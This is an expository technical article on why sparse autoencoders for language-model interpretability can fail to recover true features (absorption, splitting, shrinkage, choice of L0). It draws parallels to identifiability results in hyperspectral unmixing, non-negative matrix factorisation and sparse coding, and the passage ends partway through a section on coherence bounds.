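Suppose a dictionary has one latent for words that start with S and another for the word "short", and both fire on "short". A merged dictionary also has two latents, but its "short" latent includes the "starts with S" direction, so its first latent fires on every word that starts with S except "short". Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation exactly, so the merged one has the lower loss under a penalty on either L0 or L1. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) named this failure feature absorption because the specific latent absorbs the general feature's direction.

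The penalty is not the only problem here. Because $c$ never appears alone, the activations do not determine its direction. For any $t \le 1$,

$$p + c = (1-t)\,p + (c + t\,p),$$

so a latent along $c + tp$ works as well as one along $c$. The L1 cost is $(1-t) + \sqrt{1+t^2}$, which falls steadily as $t$ rises and is lowest at $t = 1$, the full merge. A different penalty could favour $t = 0$, but nothing in the activations shows that $t = 0$ is right.

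A weaker form of the same pressure affects features that merely overlap. Suppose $c$ appears with $p$ on a fraction $q$ of tokens and alone on a fraction $r$. Tilting its latent to $c + tp$ saves about $\lambda t q$ in L1 and adds about $t^2 r$ in squared error on the tokens where $c$ is alone. For small $\lambda$, and ignoring the decoder's offset, the loss is lowest at

$$t \approx \frac{\lambda q}{2r}.$$

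With $\lambda = 0.1$ and $q = r$, the contamination is 5%. The effect is also weaker, but still present, when the strengths of $p$ and $c$ vary independently. One merged latent then cannot reconstruct every joint token, so most of the reduction in L0 disappears, but L1 still falls wherever $p$ is at least as strong as $c$.

Chanin and colleagues first produced absorption in a toy setting with four perpendicular features and an L1-trained SAE with four latents. When the features fired independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When one feature fired only alongside a second, more general feature, the general feature's latent stopped firing on inputs that contained both, and the direction of the specific feature's latent became the sum of the two feature directions. The other two features were unaffected.

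They then looked for absorption in Gemma-2-2B, using the task of naming a word's first letter. In one published SAE, a latent that seemed to detect words starting with S had an F1 score of 0.81 (which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms). It did not fire on "short", but a latent specific to that word did. The "short" latent's direction was about a fifth as aligned with a linear readout for "starts with S" as the main latent's direction, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount along the readout's direction.

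Switching off the "short" latent hurt Gemma's ability to name the first letter far more than switching off any other latent. After Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" component from the latent's direction, switching it off no longer had a significant effect. Gemma therefore uses "starts with S" when it processes "short". The activations alone could not have provided this evidence about the true $t$.

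Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of published ones, and it became more common as SAEs got wider or sparser. It also appeared in TopK SAEs, which have no sparsity penalty. Because these SAEs fix the number of active latents, using one latent for two features frees another to reduce the error elsewhere. The reported rates are probably too low, because the study counted a case only if the main latents were completely inactive and one other latent clearly dominated. Because of absorption, a latent used to monitor for deception or bias could work on most examples but fail on a few that nobody thought to check.

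### From absorption to endless splitting

Now suppose that $p$ always occurs with exactly one of $s$ specific features. The true dictionary needs $s + 1$ latents. If each specific latent absorbs $p$, the latent for $p$ never fires, so $s$ latents are enough and the L1 per token falls from 2 to √2. The dictionary then has no separate latent for the general concept $p$. A small SAE may not have room for all the specific latents and so keeps the general one, but a larger SAE replaces it with the specific ones.

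Researchers call this feature splitting. In one well-known case, a small SAE had a single latent for base64 (a way of writing binary data as text), while a larger one had separate latents for digits, letters and ASCII characters in base64. Chanin and colleagues found one latent for words starting with a capital L and another for those starting with a lower-case l. They consider such splits fairly harmless because both latents are easy to recognise and a user can combine them.

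Splitting can occur without a hierarchy if the dictionary is wide enough. If $k$ perpendicular features of strength one often occur together, a spare latent along their sum lowers L0 from $k$ to 1 and L1 from $k$ to $\sqrt{k}$ on those tokens. Dorrell, building on work by Bach and colleagues, extends this to unlimited latents, where a dictionary with one latent per data point minimises the L1 objective. Fewer latents are enough only if several activations lie in the same direction from the decoder's offset, or if some lie so close to the offset that encoding them isn't worth the penalty.

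At that limit, every code has an L0 of at most 1, and the dictionary is a list of the data. The sparsest exact code is the true one only for inputs with a single active feature. Real SAEs are well short of this limit because they have far fewer latents than training tokens, but each increase in width leaves room for more feature combinations to have their own latents.

### What every optimal dictionary has in common

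Dorrell also derives conditions that any optimal dictionary must meet, whatever network the activations came from. They apply to classical dictionary learning with an L1 penalty. For two latents $i$ and $j$ that are sometimes both off, the condition is

$$1 - \cos\theta_{ij} \;\le\; \frac{\max\{\,z_j : z_i = 0\,\}}{\mathbb{E}[z_j]},$$

where $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between their directions. While latent $i$ is off, latent $j$ must at some point reach a certain multiple of its own average value. The multiple is 1 if the directions are perpendicular, 2 if they are opposite, and close to 0 if they nearly coincide.

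If "labrador" fires only when "dog" does, the right-hand side is zero, so the two latents would need the same direction. An optimal dictionary therefore cannot contain separate latents for "dog" and "labrador" that fire whenever those features are present, even if the network represents both. Absorption and splitting each satisfy the condition by making the latents mutually exclusive, so the absence of nested latents in an SAE is not evidence that the network lacks hierarchies. Features that each appear alone on some input can satisfy the condition much more easily.

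Dorrell checked the condition on a published GPT-2 SAE with 24,576 latents. Among the roughly 3,700 latents that fired often enough, none of the 14 million ordered pairs violated it on the kind of text used for training. This result is weaker than it sounds, because a pair can pass if $j$ fires strongly without $i$ on just one token.

The same SAE did fail on unfamiliar data. It had 22 violating pairs when applied to activations from two layers earlier, and 146 when applied to activations from four layers earlier. On French Wikipedia, a latent that normally responds to foreign words in English text fired so widely that a latent for words like "as" never fired without it. A violation can therefore be a sign that an SAE no longer suits its data.

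Under a companion condition, a feature with no latent can stay in the reconstruction error if it varies widely while each latent is off. But if "labrador" has no latent and occurs only with "dog", the optimal "dog" latent must include some of the "labrador" direction. This resembles feature hedging, in which an SAE with too few latents blends correlated features to reduce its error. Hedging requires only correlation between features, not a strict hierarchy. It differs from absorption, which can occur even when every feature has a latent and the reconstruction is perfect.

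### Whether training finds the sparsest code

An L1 penalty changes the code even when the dictionary is correct. Take an activation $x = a\,d$ with one active feature, whose direction $d$ has length one. The loss for a latent value $z \ge 0$ is

$$(a - z)^2 + \lambda z.$$

Its derivative, $-2(a - z) + \lambda$, is zero at $z = a - \lambda/2$, so the best value is

$$z^* = \max\!\left(a - \tfrac{\lambda}{2},\; 0\right).$$

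L1 shrinkage reduces every active latent by $\lambda/2$ and sets features weaker than that to zero. With $\lambda = 0.2$, a feature of strength 1 gets the value 0.9, one of strength 0.3 gets 0.2, and one of strength 0.08 gets 0. The first feature is a little over three times as strong as the second, but its value is four and a half times as large.

Dorrell measured shrinkage in the GPT-2 SAE. At an optimum, the error left along an active latent's direction should equal the amount of shrinkage. The training settings implied a median of 2.32, and the measured median was 2.38, with 90% of latents between 2.07 and 2.70. Shrinkage is a clear case of objective mismatch because the true code has a higher loss than the shrunken one. Several later designs, including Gated and TopK SAEs, avoid shrinkage.

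A larger L1 penalty doesn't always reduce the number of active latents. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* used 256 true features in 64 dimensions, and its runs reached almost perfect reconstruction without recovering those features. In one series, increasing the penalty's weight a hundredfold raised the share of latents active on a typical input from 31% to 48%, counting even minute values as active. The true share was about 2%. The median cosine similarity between features and their best matches in the dictionary was 0.47 at the weakest penalty, 0.73 at an intermediate one and 0.58 at the strongest.

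The same experiments tested whether training produces the merged directions that theory predicts. For two nested features, the optimal dictionary in classical sparse coding has one latent for the general feature and one for the sum of the two features. None of the 200 runs produced a latent that met the paper's definition of a merge, even when every specific feature fired only with its general one. Another 3,300 runs with a more common training method also produced no merges and no full recoveries. Doubling the training time in one setting raised the median cosine only from 0.727 to 0.729.

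These runs all used one random dictionary and plain ReLU SAEs. The cause could be the weak encoder, the larger number of features, the finite data or the optimiser. Absorption is well documented in real SAEs, so the theory has some predictive value, but we can't predict where training will end up from the objective's minimum alone.

### Too few and too many active latents

TopK and BatchTopK SAEs avoid shrinkage by fixing L0 directly, so researchers have to choose its value. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso argue that the correct value is the average number of features that are really active, and that a wrong choice corrupts the dictionary. Most researchers have instead treated the choice as a matter of convenience, where a lower L0 gives simpler codes but a larger error.

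A budget below the true L0 favours blended latents. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's synthetic data, which had 50 features and a true L0 of 11, a budget of five affected every latent. A budget of 18 also produced blended latents, though many others were still correct, and the cause was different. Above the true L0, the true dictionary still reconstructs everything, but the spare latents allow other dictionaries to do so too. That looks like non-identifiability rather than objective mismatch, and it was easier to repair. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso gradually lowered the budget from 20 to 11 during training, the SAE recovered the true features. It had failed to do so when they raised the budget from two.

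The amount of blending depends on how far the L0 budget falls below the true L0 and on how correlated the features are. In the five-feature version, with a true L0 of 2, blending grew as the budget fell, and at budgets below 1.7 the latents bore almost no resemblance to the true features. There was no blending when the features were uncorrelated. But the paper's proof suggests that even uncorrelated features should blend, because adding a positive amount of another feature lowers the error whenever the budget excludes an active feature. The proof assumes an SAE with no offsets, and an offset that supplies each feature's average level probably explains the difference.

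These results undermine the usual way of comparing SAE designs, which is to plot reconstruction error against L0 and choose the design with the lowest curve. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso plotted an SAE built from the true features and found that it had a higher error than the trained SAEs at L0 values below 11, including at an L0 of 1, where the trained latents were badly scrambled. A training method that found the true features would therefore look worse than existing methods wherever L0 was set too low.

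Without the true features, the correct L0 has to come from some other signal. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose the average absolute cosine between pairs of dictionary directions:

$$c_{\text{dec}} = \frac{2}{m(m-1)} \sum_{i<j} \big|\cos(d_i, d_j)\big|.$$

If two latents both contain part of the same third feature, their directions become more similar. If that feature makes up $\gamma_i$ of one and $\gamma_j$ of the other, and their other components are perpendicular, their cosine is $\gamma_i\gamma_j$. In the 50-feature data, $c_{\text{dec}}$ was lowest at the true L0 of 11, and it was still roughly lowest there when the features had to overlap in 40 dimensions.

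Chanin and Garriga-Alonso then trained BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B. In both models, $c_{\text{dec}}$ rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Predictors restricted to a few latents, tested on more than 100 classification tasks, also did best near an L0 of 200. Most of the published SAEs they surveyed have an L0 below 100.

$c_{\text{dec}}$ is better at ruling out an L0 that is too low than at finding the right one. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that the curve can be nearly flat over a wide range of L0 and that it doesn't match prediction accuracy perfectly at high L0. A low $c_{\text{dec}}$ also doesn't show that the autoencoder has recovered the true features. Random directions in Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions would have an average absolute cosine of about $\sqrt{2/(\pi \cdot 2304)} \approx 0.017$, despite matching no features. And if a model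 gives related concepts similar directions, the true dictionary may not have the lowest $c_{\text{dec}}$.

Chanin and colleagues found a different L0 range in their first-letter tests on Gemma-2-2B. Individual latents were most accurate at an L0 of about 25–50 in the first half of the model and 50–100 in the second half. They warn against treating these values as optimal because the results varied by letter. Their tests also measured how well a single latent did on spelling, while the other test let a predictor combine several latents on many subjects.

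A single L0 may not be correct for a whole SAE. At an L0 of 750 on Gemma-2-2B, some BatchTopK latents seemed to become purer while others became more mixed. BatchTopK applies the same threshold to all latents, which could be too low for some and too high for others, whereas JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent. In the synthetic data, JumpReLU SAEs settled near the true L0 over a wide range of penalty weights, and on Gemma they kept more of their prediction accuracy at high L0 than BatchTopK SAEs did.

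### Counting the cost of the dictionary

*Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) justifies sparsity without assuming that L0 is the right measure, by treating an SAE as a way to compress activations. Its MDL-SAEs apply the minimum description length principle, under which the best explanation of some data is the one that lets a sender transmit the data in the fewest bits. By this standard, a sparse code is good because it takes fewer bits to send. But a wider dictionary adds bits that L0 and L1 don't measure, since the sender has more directions to transmit and needs longer labels to specify which latents are active.

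A simple version of the calculation shows how this limits splitting. To transmit $T$ activations with $k$ active latents each, using $b$ bits per number, the sender needs roughly

$$\underbrace{m\,n\,b}_{\text{dictionary}} \;+\; \underbrace{T\,k\,(\log_2 m + b)}_{\text{codes}} \quad \text{bits},$$

plus whatever it takes to correct the reconstruction error. Let the activations have $n = 4{,}096$ dimensions, the SAE have $m = 131{,}072$ latents, and each number take 8 bits. One more direction costs $4{,}096 \times 8 = 32{,}768$ bits. Each active latent that it makes unnecessary saves $17 + 8 = 25$ bits. In a sample of a million tokens, a latent that replaces two others must therefore do so on about 1,300 tokens to pay for itself. A latent for a single token can save at most 1,575 bits when 64 latents are active, so a dictionary that lists the data is far too expensive. The limit loosens as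 the sample grows, because rarer combinations then recur often enough to justify a latent.

However, the shortest description need not be the true one. In the absorption example, replacing $c$ with $m$ leaves the dictionary the same size and removes one active latent each time "short" appears. This saves 25 bits per occurrence, so minimum description length favours absorption, as L1 does. A different code could avoid this by using the label for "short" to signal "starts with S" as well, which would make descriptions with the true dictionary about as short as those with the merged one. The ranking of dictionaries therefore depends on the assumptions built into the code about how features occur together.

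The method also cannot select an L0 for a given width because, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out, it can only compare SAEs with nearly equal reconstruction error. And a description of the activations, however short, leaves out how later layers use them. Chanin and colleagues learned that Gemma uses the "starts with S" feature on the word "short" by switching off latents and observing the model's output.

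## How pure pixels settle the answer in hyperspectral unmixing

In the absorption example, the word "short" always starts with S, so the activations alone could not determine the direction of the "short" feature. Researchers who analyse satellite images face a simpler problem of the same kind, called hyperspectral unmixing, and have worked out which data are enough to solve it.

### Pixels as mixtures

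An ordinary colour camera measures light in three wavelength bands. A hyperspectral camera measures it in hundreds or thousands, and the measurements for one pixel form its spectrum. Materials reflect light differently, so a spectrum can identify a material. But one pixel of a satellite image often covers several materials. Rasti, Zouaoui and colleagues (2023), in *Image Processing and Machine Learning for Hyperspectral Unmixing*, give the example of a pixel that is 20% water, 50% soil and 30% tree. Its spectrum is roughly the average of the three materials' spectra, weighted by those shares.

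The spectrum of a pure material is called an endmember, and a material's share of a pixel is its abundance. Blind unmixing means estimating both from the image alone. Most methods assume the linear mixing model:

$$x_i = \sum_{j=1}^{r} a_{ij}\, m_j + w_i, \qquad a_{ij} \ge 0, \qquad \sum_{j=1}^{r} a_{ij} = 1.$$

Here $x_i$ is the spectrum of pixel $i$, $m_j$ is the $j$-th of $r$ endmembers, $a_{ij}$ is its abundance in that pixel, and $w_i$ is noise. The formula resembles the one for superposition, with endmembers in place of feature directions and abundances in place of strengths, except that each pixel's abundances must sum to one.

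Bioucas-Dias, Plaza and colleagues (2012) explain in *Hyperspectral Unmixing Overview* that the model is a good approximation when each ray of light meets only one material before it reaches the camera. It fails when light bounces between materials or when they are mixed as fine grains. Even where the model holds, the list of endmembers depends partly on the purpose. Their example is a brick surface with plants growing through the cracks. Someone who doesn't need to measure the mortar can treat brick and mortar as one material, but someone who wants to remove an invasive plant needs separate endmembers for two similar plants.

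Without noise, every pixel is a weighted average of the endmembers. With two endmembers, the pixels therefore lie on the line segment between them, and with three they lie inside a triangle. In general, they lie inside a simplex whose corners are the endmembers, so unmixing amounts to finding those corners from the pixels.

### Two materials on a line

With two endmembers, one number gives a pixel's position on the line. If the true endmembers are at 0 and 1, a pixel at 0.3 contains 30% of the second material. Suppose the purest pixels are at 0.2 and 0.8.

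Now take any two candidate endmembers $b_1 \le 0.2$ and $b_2 \ge 0.8$. A pixel at $x$ gets the abundance

$$\frac{x - b_1}{b_2 - b_1}$$

of the second material, which is always between 0 and 1, and the reconstruction is exact. The table shows four of the infinitely many pairs that fit.

| Candidate endmembers | Abundance at 0.2 | Abundance at 0.5 | Abundance at 0.8 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
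| 0 and 1 (true) | 20% | 50% | 80% | 0 |
| 0.2 and 0.8 | 0% | 50% | 100% | 0 |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 12.5% | 50% | 87.5% | 0 |
| −0.5 and 1 | 47% | 67% | 87% | 0 |

Reconstruction error cannot distinguish between these pairs. An L1 penalty on the abundances cannot either, because the abundances in every row sum to one. No other loss would work in general. A different scene, with endmembers at 0.1 and 0.9 and abundances between 12.5% and 87.5%, could produce exactly the same pixels. Any method that uses only the pixels must give the same answer for both scenes, so it is wrong about at least one of them.

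Now suppose the image also contains pure pixels, at 0 and 1. The candidates must then satisfy $b_1 \le 0$ and $b_2 \ge 1$, because otherwise one of the pure pixels would need a negative abundance. This rules out fits that are too tight, including the second and third rows of the table, but still allows fits that are too loose, such as the fourth row and any wider pair.

Excluding the loose fits requires another rule. One option is to require every endmember to be a pixel in the image. Another is to choose the simplex with the smallest volume, which on a line is the shortest segment. Both rules select the two outermost pixels, which are the true endmembers if the image contains pure pixels.

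If the purest pixels are at 0.2 and 0.8, the same rules give 0.2 and 0.8, again with zero error. Lin, Ma and colleagues (2014) prove in *Identifiability of the Simplex Volume Minimization Criterion for Blind Hyperspectral Unmixing* that with two endmembers, the smallest segment is the true one if and only if the image contains a pure pixel of each material.

We can compare the loss of the true solution with that of the learned one, as one can for an SAE on synthetic data, and the result differs in each case. If the loss is reconstruction error alone, the two are equal. If the loss favors the shortest segment and there are no pure pixels, the true solution has the higher loss, because its length is 1 and the other's is 0.6. With pure pixels, the true solution has the lower loss. The second case meets the definition of objective mismatch, but the volume rule isn't really at fault, since it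 works once two pure pixels are added to the image. A loss can therefore seem bad when it is reasonable but the data do not determine the answer.

### Searching for the pure pixels

The pure-pixel assumption is that every endmember appears unmixed in at least one pixel. Unmixing is then a search for those pixels. In *Self-Dictionary Sparse Regression for Hyperspectral Unmixing*, Fu, Ma and colleagues (2014) look for the smallest set of pixels whose weighted averages can produce all the others. The size of this set also gives the number of endmembers, which many methods require in advance. Fu and colleagues prove that without noise, a simple greedy search picks a pure pixel at every step and finds one for each endmember.

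Their search is closely related to the successive projection algorithm (SPA), which repeats two steps:

1. Select the pixel whose spectrum is longest as a vector.
2. Subtract from every pixel its component along the selected one.

Take an image with two bands, endmembers $(2, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$, and one pixel that mixes them equally.

| Pixel | Spectrum | Length | After step 2 | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
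| First material | (2, 0) | 2.00 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Second material | (1, 1) | 1.41 | (0, 1) | 1 |
| Equal mixture | (1.5, 0.5) | 1.58 | (0, 0.5) | 0.5 |

SPA selects the first material, then the second. Without the subtraction, it would have selected the mixed pixel instead of the second pure one, because the mixed pixel starts out longer.

The method works because a weighted average of vectors is never longer than the longest of them:

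$$\Big\lVert \sum_j a_j m_j \Big\rVert \;\le\; \sum_j a_j \lVert m_j \rVert \;\le\; \max_j \lVert m_j \rVert.$$

So no mixture can be longer than the longest endmember. After the subtraction, each pixel is still a mixture of what remains of the endmembers, in the same proportions, so the argument applies again. Vertex component analysis, a popular relative of SPA, picks a random direction perpendicular to the endmembers it has found so far and selects the pixel furthest along that direction.

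Noise can be a serious problem for SPA when materials have similar spectra. Let $\varepsilon$ be the length of the largest noise vector, and let $\kappa$ be the length of the longest endmember divided by the smallest singular value of the matrix of endmembers. This ratio is large when the endmembers are nearly linearly dependent; for $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 0.1)$, it is about 14. If the noise is small enough, SPA finds each endmember to within a constant times $\varepsilon\kappa^2$. *On the Robustness of the Successive Projection Algorithm* (Barbarino and Gillis, 2024) shows that this bound cannot be improved for three or more endmembers, but that for two the error is at most a constant times $\varepsilon\kappa$.

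Gillis and Ma (2014), in *Enhancing Pure-Pixel Identification Performance via Preconditioning*, point out that $\kappa$ can be large for real images because spectra often share similar patterns. To correct for this, they multiply the data by a matrix that makes the endmembers more nearly perpendicular. One can estimate this matrix from the output of an initial SPA run, which reduces the error from the order of $\varepsilon\kappa^2$ to $\varepsilon\kappa$. Whitening can have a similar effect, but how well it works depends on the materials' abundances.

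SPA is also sensitive to outliers. If a faulty pixel's spectrum has an unusually large norm, SPA will select that pixel first. Newer variants use the average or median of several pixels near each corner, but this helps only if the image contains several nearly pure pixels of each material.

### When no pixel is pure

In the 1990s, Craig proposed enclosing the pixels in the smallest possible simplex and taking its corners as the endmembers, whether or not any pixel is pure. Without pure pixels, this method always fails for two endmembers but can succeed for three or more.

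Suppose an image has three materials. For each pair of materials, it contains one pixel with shares $\alpha$ and $1 - \alpha$ and another with those shares reversed, where $\alpha$ is more than one half. These six pixels lie on the edges of the true triangle, two on each edge, and none is at a corner. Lin and colleagues prove that if $\alpha$ is above two thirds, the true triangle is the unique smallest triangle that contains all six pixels.

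A short calculation shows where the two thirds comes from. No material's share exceeds $\alpha$ in any of the six pixels, so they all also lie in the triangle of mixtures with

$$a_1 \le \alpha, \qquad a_2 \le \alpha, \qquad a_3 \le \alpha, \qquad a_1 + a_2 + a_3 = 1,$$

where the shares may be negative. This second triangle is upside down relative to the true one. To find its size, let $t_j = \alpha - a_j$. The three $t_j$ are non-negative and sum to $3\alpha - 1$, so its sides are $3\alpha - 1$ times as long as those of the true triangle. At $\alpha = 0.8$, it has almost twice the area of the true triangle. At $\alpha = 0.6$, it has only 64% of the area, so minimising area gives the wrong answer. One of its corners is then 60% of the first material plus 60% of the second minus 20% of the third, which is not the spectrum of any material in the scene.

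For any number of endmembers, Lin and colleagues measure a pixel's purity by the length of its list of abundances, $\sqrt{\sum_j a_j^2}$. This is 1 for a pure pixel and $1/\sqrt{r}$ for an equal mixture of all $r$ materials. Their uniform purity level $\gamma$ describes the whole image. It is the largest value, up to 1, for which every possible mixture with purity $\gamma$ or less is a weighted average of mixtures in the image. The smallest simplex is the true one if

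$$\gamma > \frac{1}{\sqrt{r-1}} \qquad (r \ge 3).$$

The right-hand side is the purity of a pixel that lacks one material and contains equal amounts of the others. It is 0.71 for three materials and 0.33 for ten, while a pure-pixel image has $\gamma = 1$.

A few fairly pure pixels are not enough to meet this condition. With six pixels and $\alpha = 0.6$, each pixel has a purity of 0.72, just above the threshold, but $\gamma$ is only 0.66. With $\alpha = 0.8$, $\gamma$ is 0.81. Lin and colleagues also prove that this method cannot recover the endmembers if no pixel's purity exceeds the threshold. They checked the theory on simulated images with 1,000 pixels and 224 bands, capping pixel purity at different levels. The endmember error was zero when the cap was above the threshold and positive otherwise.

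Adding materials lowers the threshold but requires more varied pixels. With four or more materials, any $\alpha$ above one half is enough. The pairwise construction needs $r(r-1)$ pixels for $r$ materials, which is 90 for ten.

Theorists usually call this requirement the sufficiently scattered condition. *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* (Barbarino, Gillis and Saha, 2025) shows that it is equivalent to the purity threshold for three or more endmembers. The observed abundances must surround, with some margin, the largest ball that fits inside the simplex of all possible abundances, so each material must be absent from at least $r - 1$ pixels. Without pure pixels, the evidence comes from many pixels that each lack some material, so sparsity still matters, but the pixels need not be very sparse.

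The condition is hard to check because it depends on the unknown abundances. Even with known abundances, computing $\gamma$ is NP-hard, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. Finding the smallest simplex is also NP-hard, although approximate algorithms often work well.

Bioucas-Dias and colleagues compared two pure-pixel methods with two minimum-volume methods on simulated images of 5,000 pixels, each with five endmembers and some noise.

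| Simulated image | Pure-pixel methods | Minimum-volume methods |
|---|---|---|
| Pure pixels present | Very good | Very good |
| No pure pixels, abundances spread evenly | Worse | Good |
| No abundance above 80% | Much worse | Good |
| All pixels highly mixed | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |

For highly mixed images, the remaining option is to assume something about how the abundances vary. In the line example, suppose the pixel positions have a standard deviation of 0.15. If the abundances also have a standard deviation of 0.15, the endmembers must be 1 apart, but if the abundances' standard deviation is 0.25, the endmembers must be 0.6 apart. Such an assumption lets the data determine the endmembers, but a wrong one would give the wrong endmembers without increasing reconstruction error.

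### Volume as a penalty

A strict minimum-volume method encloses every pixel, so noise that pushes pixels outside the true simplex makes the estimate too large. Many methods therefore let some pixels fall outside and minimise the reconstruction error plus a penalty on volume. The penalty also biases the estimate, even when pure pixels are present.

On the line, let a fraction $f$ of the pixels be pure, half of them at 0 and half at 1, with the rest well inside. If the candidate endmembers are at $\delta$ and $1 - \delta$, each pure pixel has a squared error of $\delta^2$ and the others have none. With a penalty of $\lambda$ times the segment's length, the loss is

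$$f\delta^2 + \lambda(1 - 2\delta),$$

which is lowest at $\delta = \lambda/f$. With $\lambda = 0.01$ and 10% of pixels pure, the estimated endmembers are 0.1 and 0.9. The bias is worse when pure pixels are rarer, because the reconstruction error is an average over all pixels while the penalty is not.

This resembles the shrinkage that an L1 penalty causes in SAEs. The loss is clearly badly chosen, because the pixels determine the endmembers and lowering $\lambda$ moves the estimate towards them. Without pure pixels, lowering $\lambda$ would only move the estimate towards 0.2 and 0.8.

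Noise also makes the threshold for $\gamma$ less useful. Barbarino and colleagues give the first proof that minimum volume can recover the endmembers from noisy data. Their version of the method finds the smallest simplex that reconstructs every pixel to within $\varepsilon$. If $\gamma$ is well above the threshold and the noise is small enough, the error in the endmembers grows at most in proportion to $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. But the amount of noise the theorem allows falls to zero as $\gamma$ approaches the threshold, where a tiny disturbance can change the answer completely.

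### Separability and anchor words

The same ideas appear in non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF), which approximates a table of non-negative numbers as the product of two smaller non-negative tables. Unmixing is a special case in which one table holds the components (endmembers) and the other holds their weights (abundances). In general NMF the weights need not sum to one, so doubling a component and halving its weights leaves the product unchanged. *On Identifiability of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2017) therefore defines an identifiable factorisation as one that is unique up to the order and scale of the components.

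In *When Does Non-Negative Matrix Factorization Give a Correct Decomposition into Parts?*, Donoho and Stodden (2003) asked when non-negativity alone makes the answer unique. Without a fixed sum, the data lie in a cone instead of a simplex, and the components are the cone's edges. They proved that only one cone fits if the data spread across the boundaries of the non-negative region in the right way. Their examples are collections of images built from movable parts. Each position of a part must have its own pixel, and the collection must include every combination of positions.

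A two-band example shows how non-negativity can replace the volume rule. Let the endmembers be $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and let the image contain a pure pixel of each. A looser fit would need an endmember such as $(1.1, -0.1)$, but no material reflects a negative amount of light, so only the true endmembers fit. If they were $(0.8, 0.3)$ and $(0.3, 0.8)$ instead, looser fits would be possible, and the volume rule would be necessary again.

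Donoho and Stodden called the pure-pixel condition separability, the name most of the NMF literature now uses. Later work relaxed it. According to *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* (2018), plain NMF has a unique solution if both tables, the endmembers and the abundances, are sufficiently scattered. With volume minimisation, only the abundances need to be. *Maximum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2026) maximises the volume of the abundances instead, and it succeeds under the same condition when there is no noise.

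In topic models, which describe documents as mixtures of subjects, separability means that every topic has at least one "anchor word" that appears in no other topic. "Shortstop" might appear only in a topic about baseball. Its pattern of use across documents then shows how much each document is about baseball, just as a pure pixel shows the spectrum of its material. Arora and colleagues used this assumption to solve in polynomial time a problem that is NP-hard in general.

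Behdin and Mazumder (2021) note in *Archetypal Analysis for Sparse Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* that it is usually hard to verify whether real data satisfy the assumption. They avoid the assumption by choosing, among components that fit the data well enough, the ones closest to the data's convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of the data points. Some SAEs also build their dictionaries from this hull. Such a rule makes the components more stable, but on the line with purest pixels at 0.2 and 0.8, it would still return those two points.

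### More directions than dimensions

Some unmixing methods closely resemble SAEs. *Optimal Transport Based Hyperspectral Unmixing for Highly Mixed Observations* (2025) uses an autoencoder whose encoder outputs non-negative abundances that sum to one. Its decoder is a single matrix whose columns are the estimated endmembers. The important difference from an SAE is the size of the code.

An image usually has far fewer endmembers than bands. With five endmembers and 224 bands, each pixel gives 224 equations for five unknown abundances. If the endmembers are known and linearly independent, ordinary least squares recovers the abundances, so theorists can concentrate on finding the endmembers.

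An SAE has more latents than dimensions, so a known dictionary does not fix the code. In Cui and colleagues' example with two opposite features, sparsity favoured the wrong code. In other cases it cannot choose at all. Take four directions in three dimensions:

$$d_1 = (1, 0, 1), \quad d_2 = (0, 1, 1), \quad d_3 = (-1, 0, 1), \quad d_4 = (0, -1, 1).$$

Suppose each direction appears alone in some activation, so that these pure activations reveal the full dictionary. The activation $(0, 0, 2)$ still equals both $d_1 + d_3$ and $d_2 + d_4$, and no single direction can produce it. Both codes are non-negative with an L0 and L1 of 2, so the code remains ambiguous even with a sparsity penalty. Unmixing with a large library of laboratory spectra, as in *MiSiSUn* (2026), also involves choosing among more candidates than are needed.

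Having more endmembers than dimensions also limits the methods for finding the dictionary. The usual measure of volume is the determinant of $M^\top M$, where the columns of $M$ are the endmembers. This determinant is then always zero, so minimising it cannot distinguish one SAE dictionary from another. SPA can find at most as many endmembers as there are dimensions. A variant that keeps the weights non-negative can find more, provided that each is a corner of the data's convex hull.

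Feature strengths also do not sum to one, so an activation with two features can be longer than either feature alone. Two perpendicular features of strength one add up to a vector of length 1.41, and SPA would select that mixture first. Unmixing researchers correct for differences in brightness by rescaling every pixel onto a common plane, which requires a direction that has a positive dot product with every pixel. No such direction exists if the features point all around the origin. With three directions 120 degrees apart, for example, every activation in their plane is a non-negative combination of the three, so the cone they form has no edges to find.

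## When a sparse autoencoder can recover the true features

A code can be unique even when the dictionary has more directions than dimensions. Classical sparse coding theory gives conditions under which this holds, and further conditions under which the data also determine the dictionary.

### When a sparse code is unique

The spark of a dictionary $D$ is the smallest number of its directions that are linearly dependent. Suppose two different codes $z$ and $z'$ produce the same activation. Then $D(z - z') = 0$, so $z - z'$ must have at least $\operatorname{spark}(D)$ non-zero entries. It cannot have more than the two codes have between them, so

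$$\lVert z \rVert_0 + \lVert z' \rVert_0 \;\ge\; \operatorname{spark}(D).$$

Therefore, if a code has fewer than $\operatorname{spark}(D)/2$ active entries, no other code that sparse produces the same reconstruction. In the earlier example of four directions in three dimensions, any three directions are linearly independent, but $d_1 + d_3 = d_2 + d_4$, so the spark is 4. The guarantee then covers only codes with one active entry, which excludes the ambiguous codes because they had two.

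Computing the spark of a large dictionary is intractable, so theorists often use coherence, the largest absolute cosine $\mu$ between two directions. The spark is at least $1 + 1/\mu$, which gives Donoho and Elad's limit of fewer than $(1 + 1/\mu)/2$ active entries. Coherence is easy to compute, but the limit is very strict. For $m$ directions in $n$ dimensions,

$$\mu \;\ge\; \sqrt{\frac{m-n}{n(m-1)}}.$$

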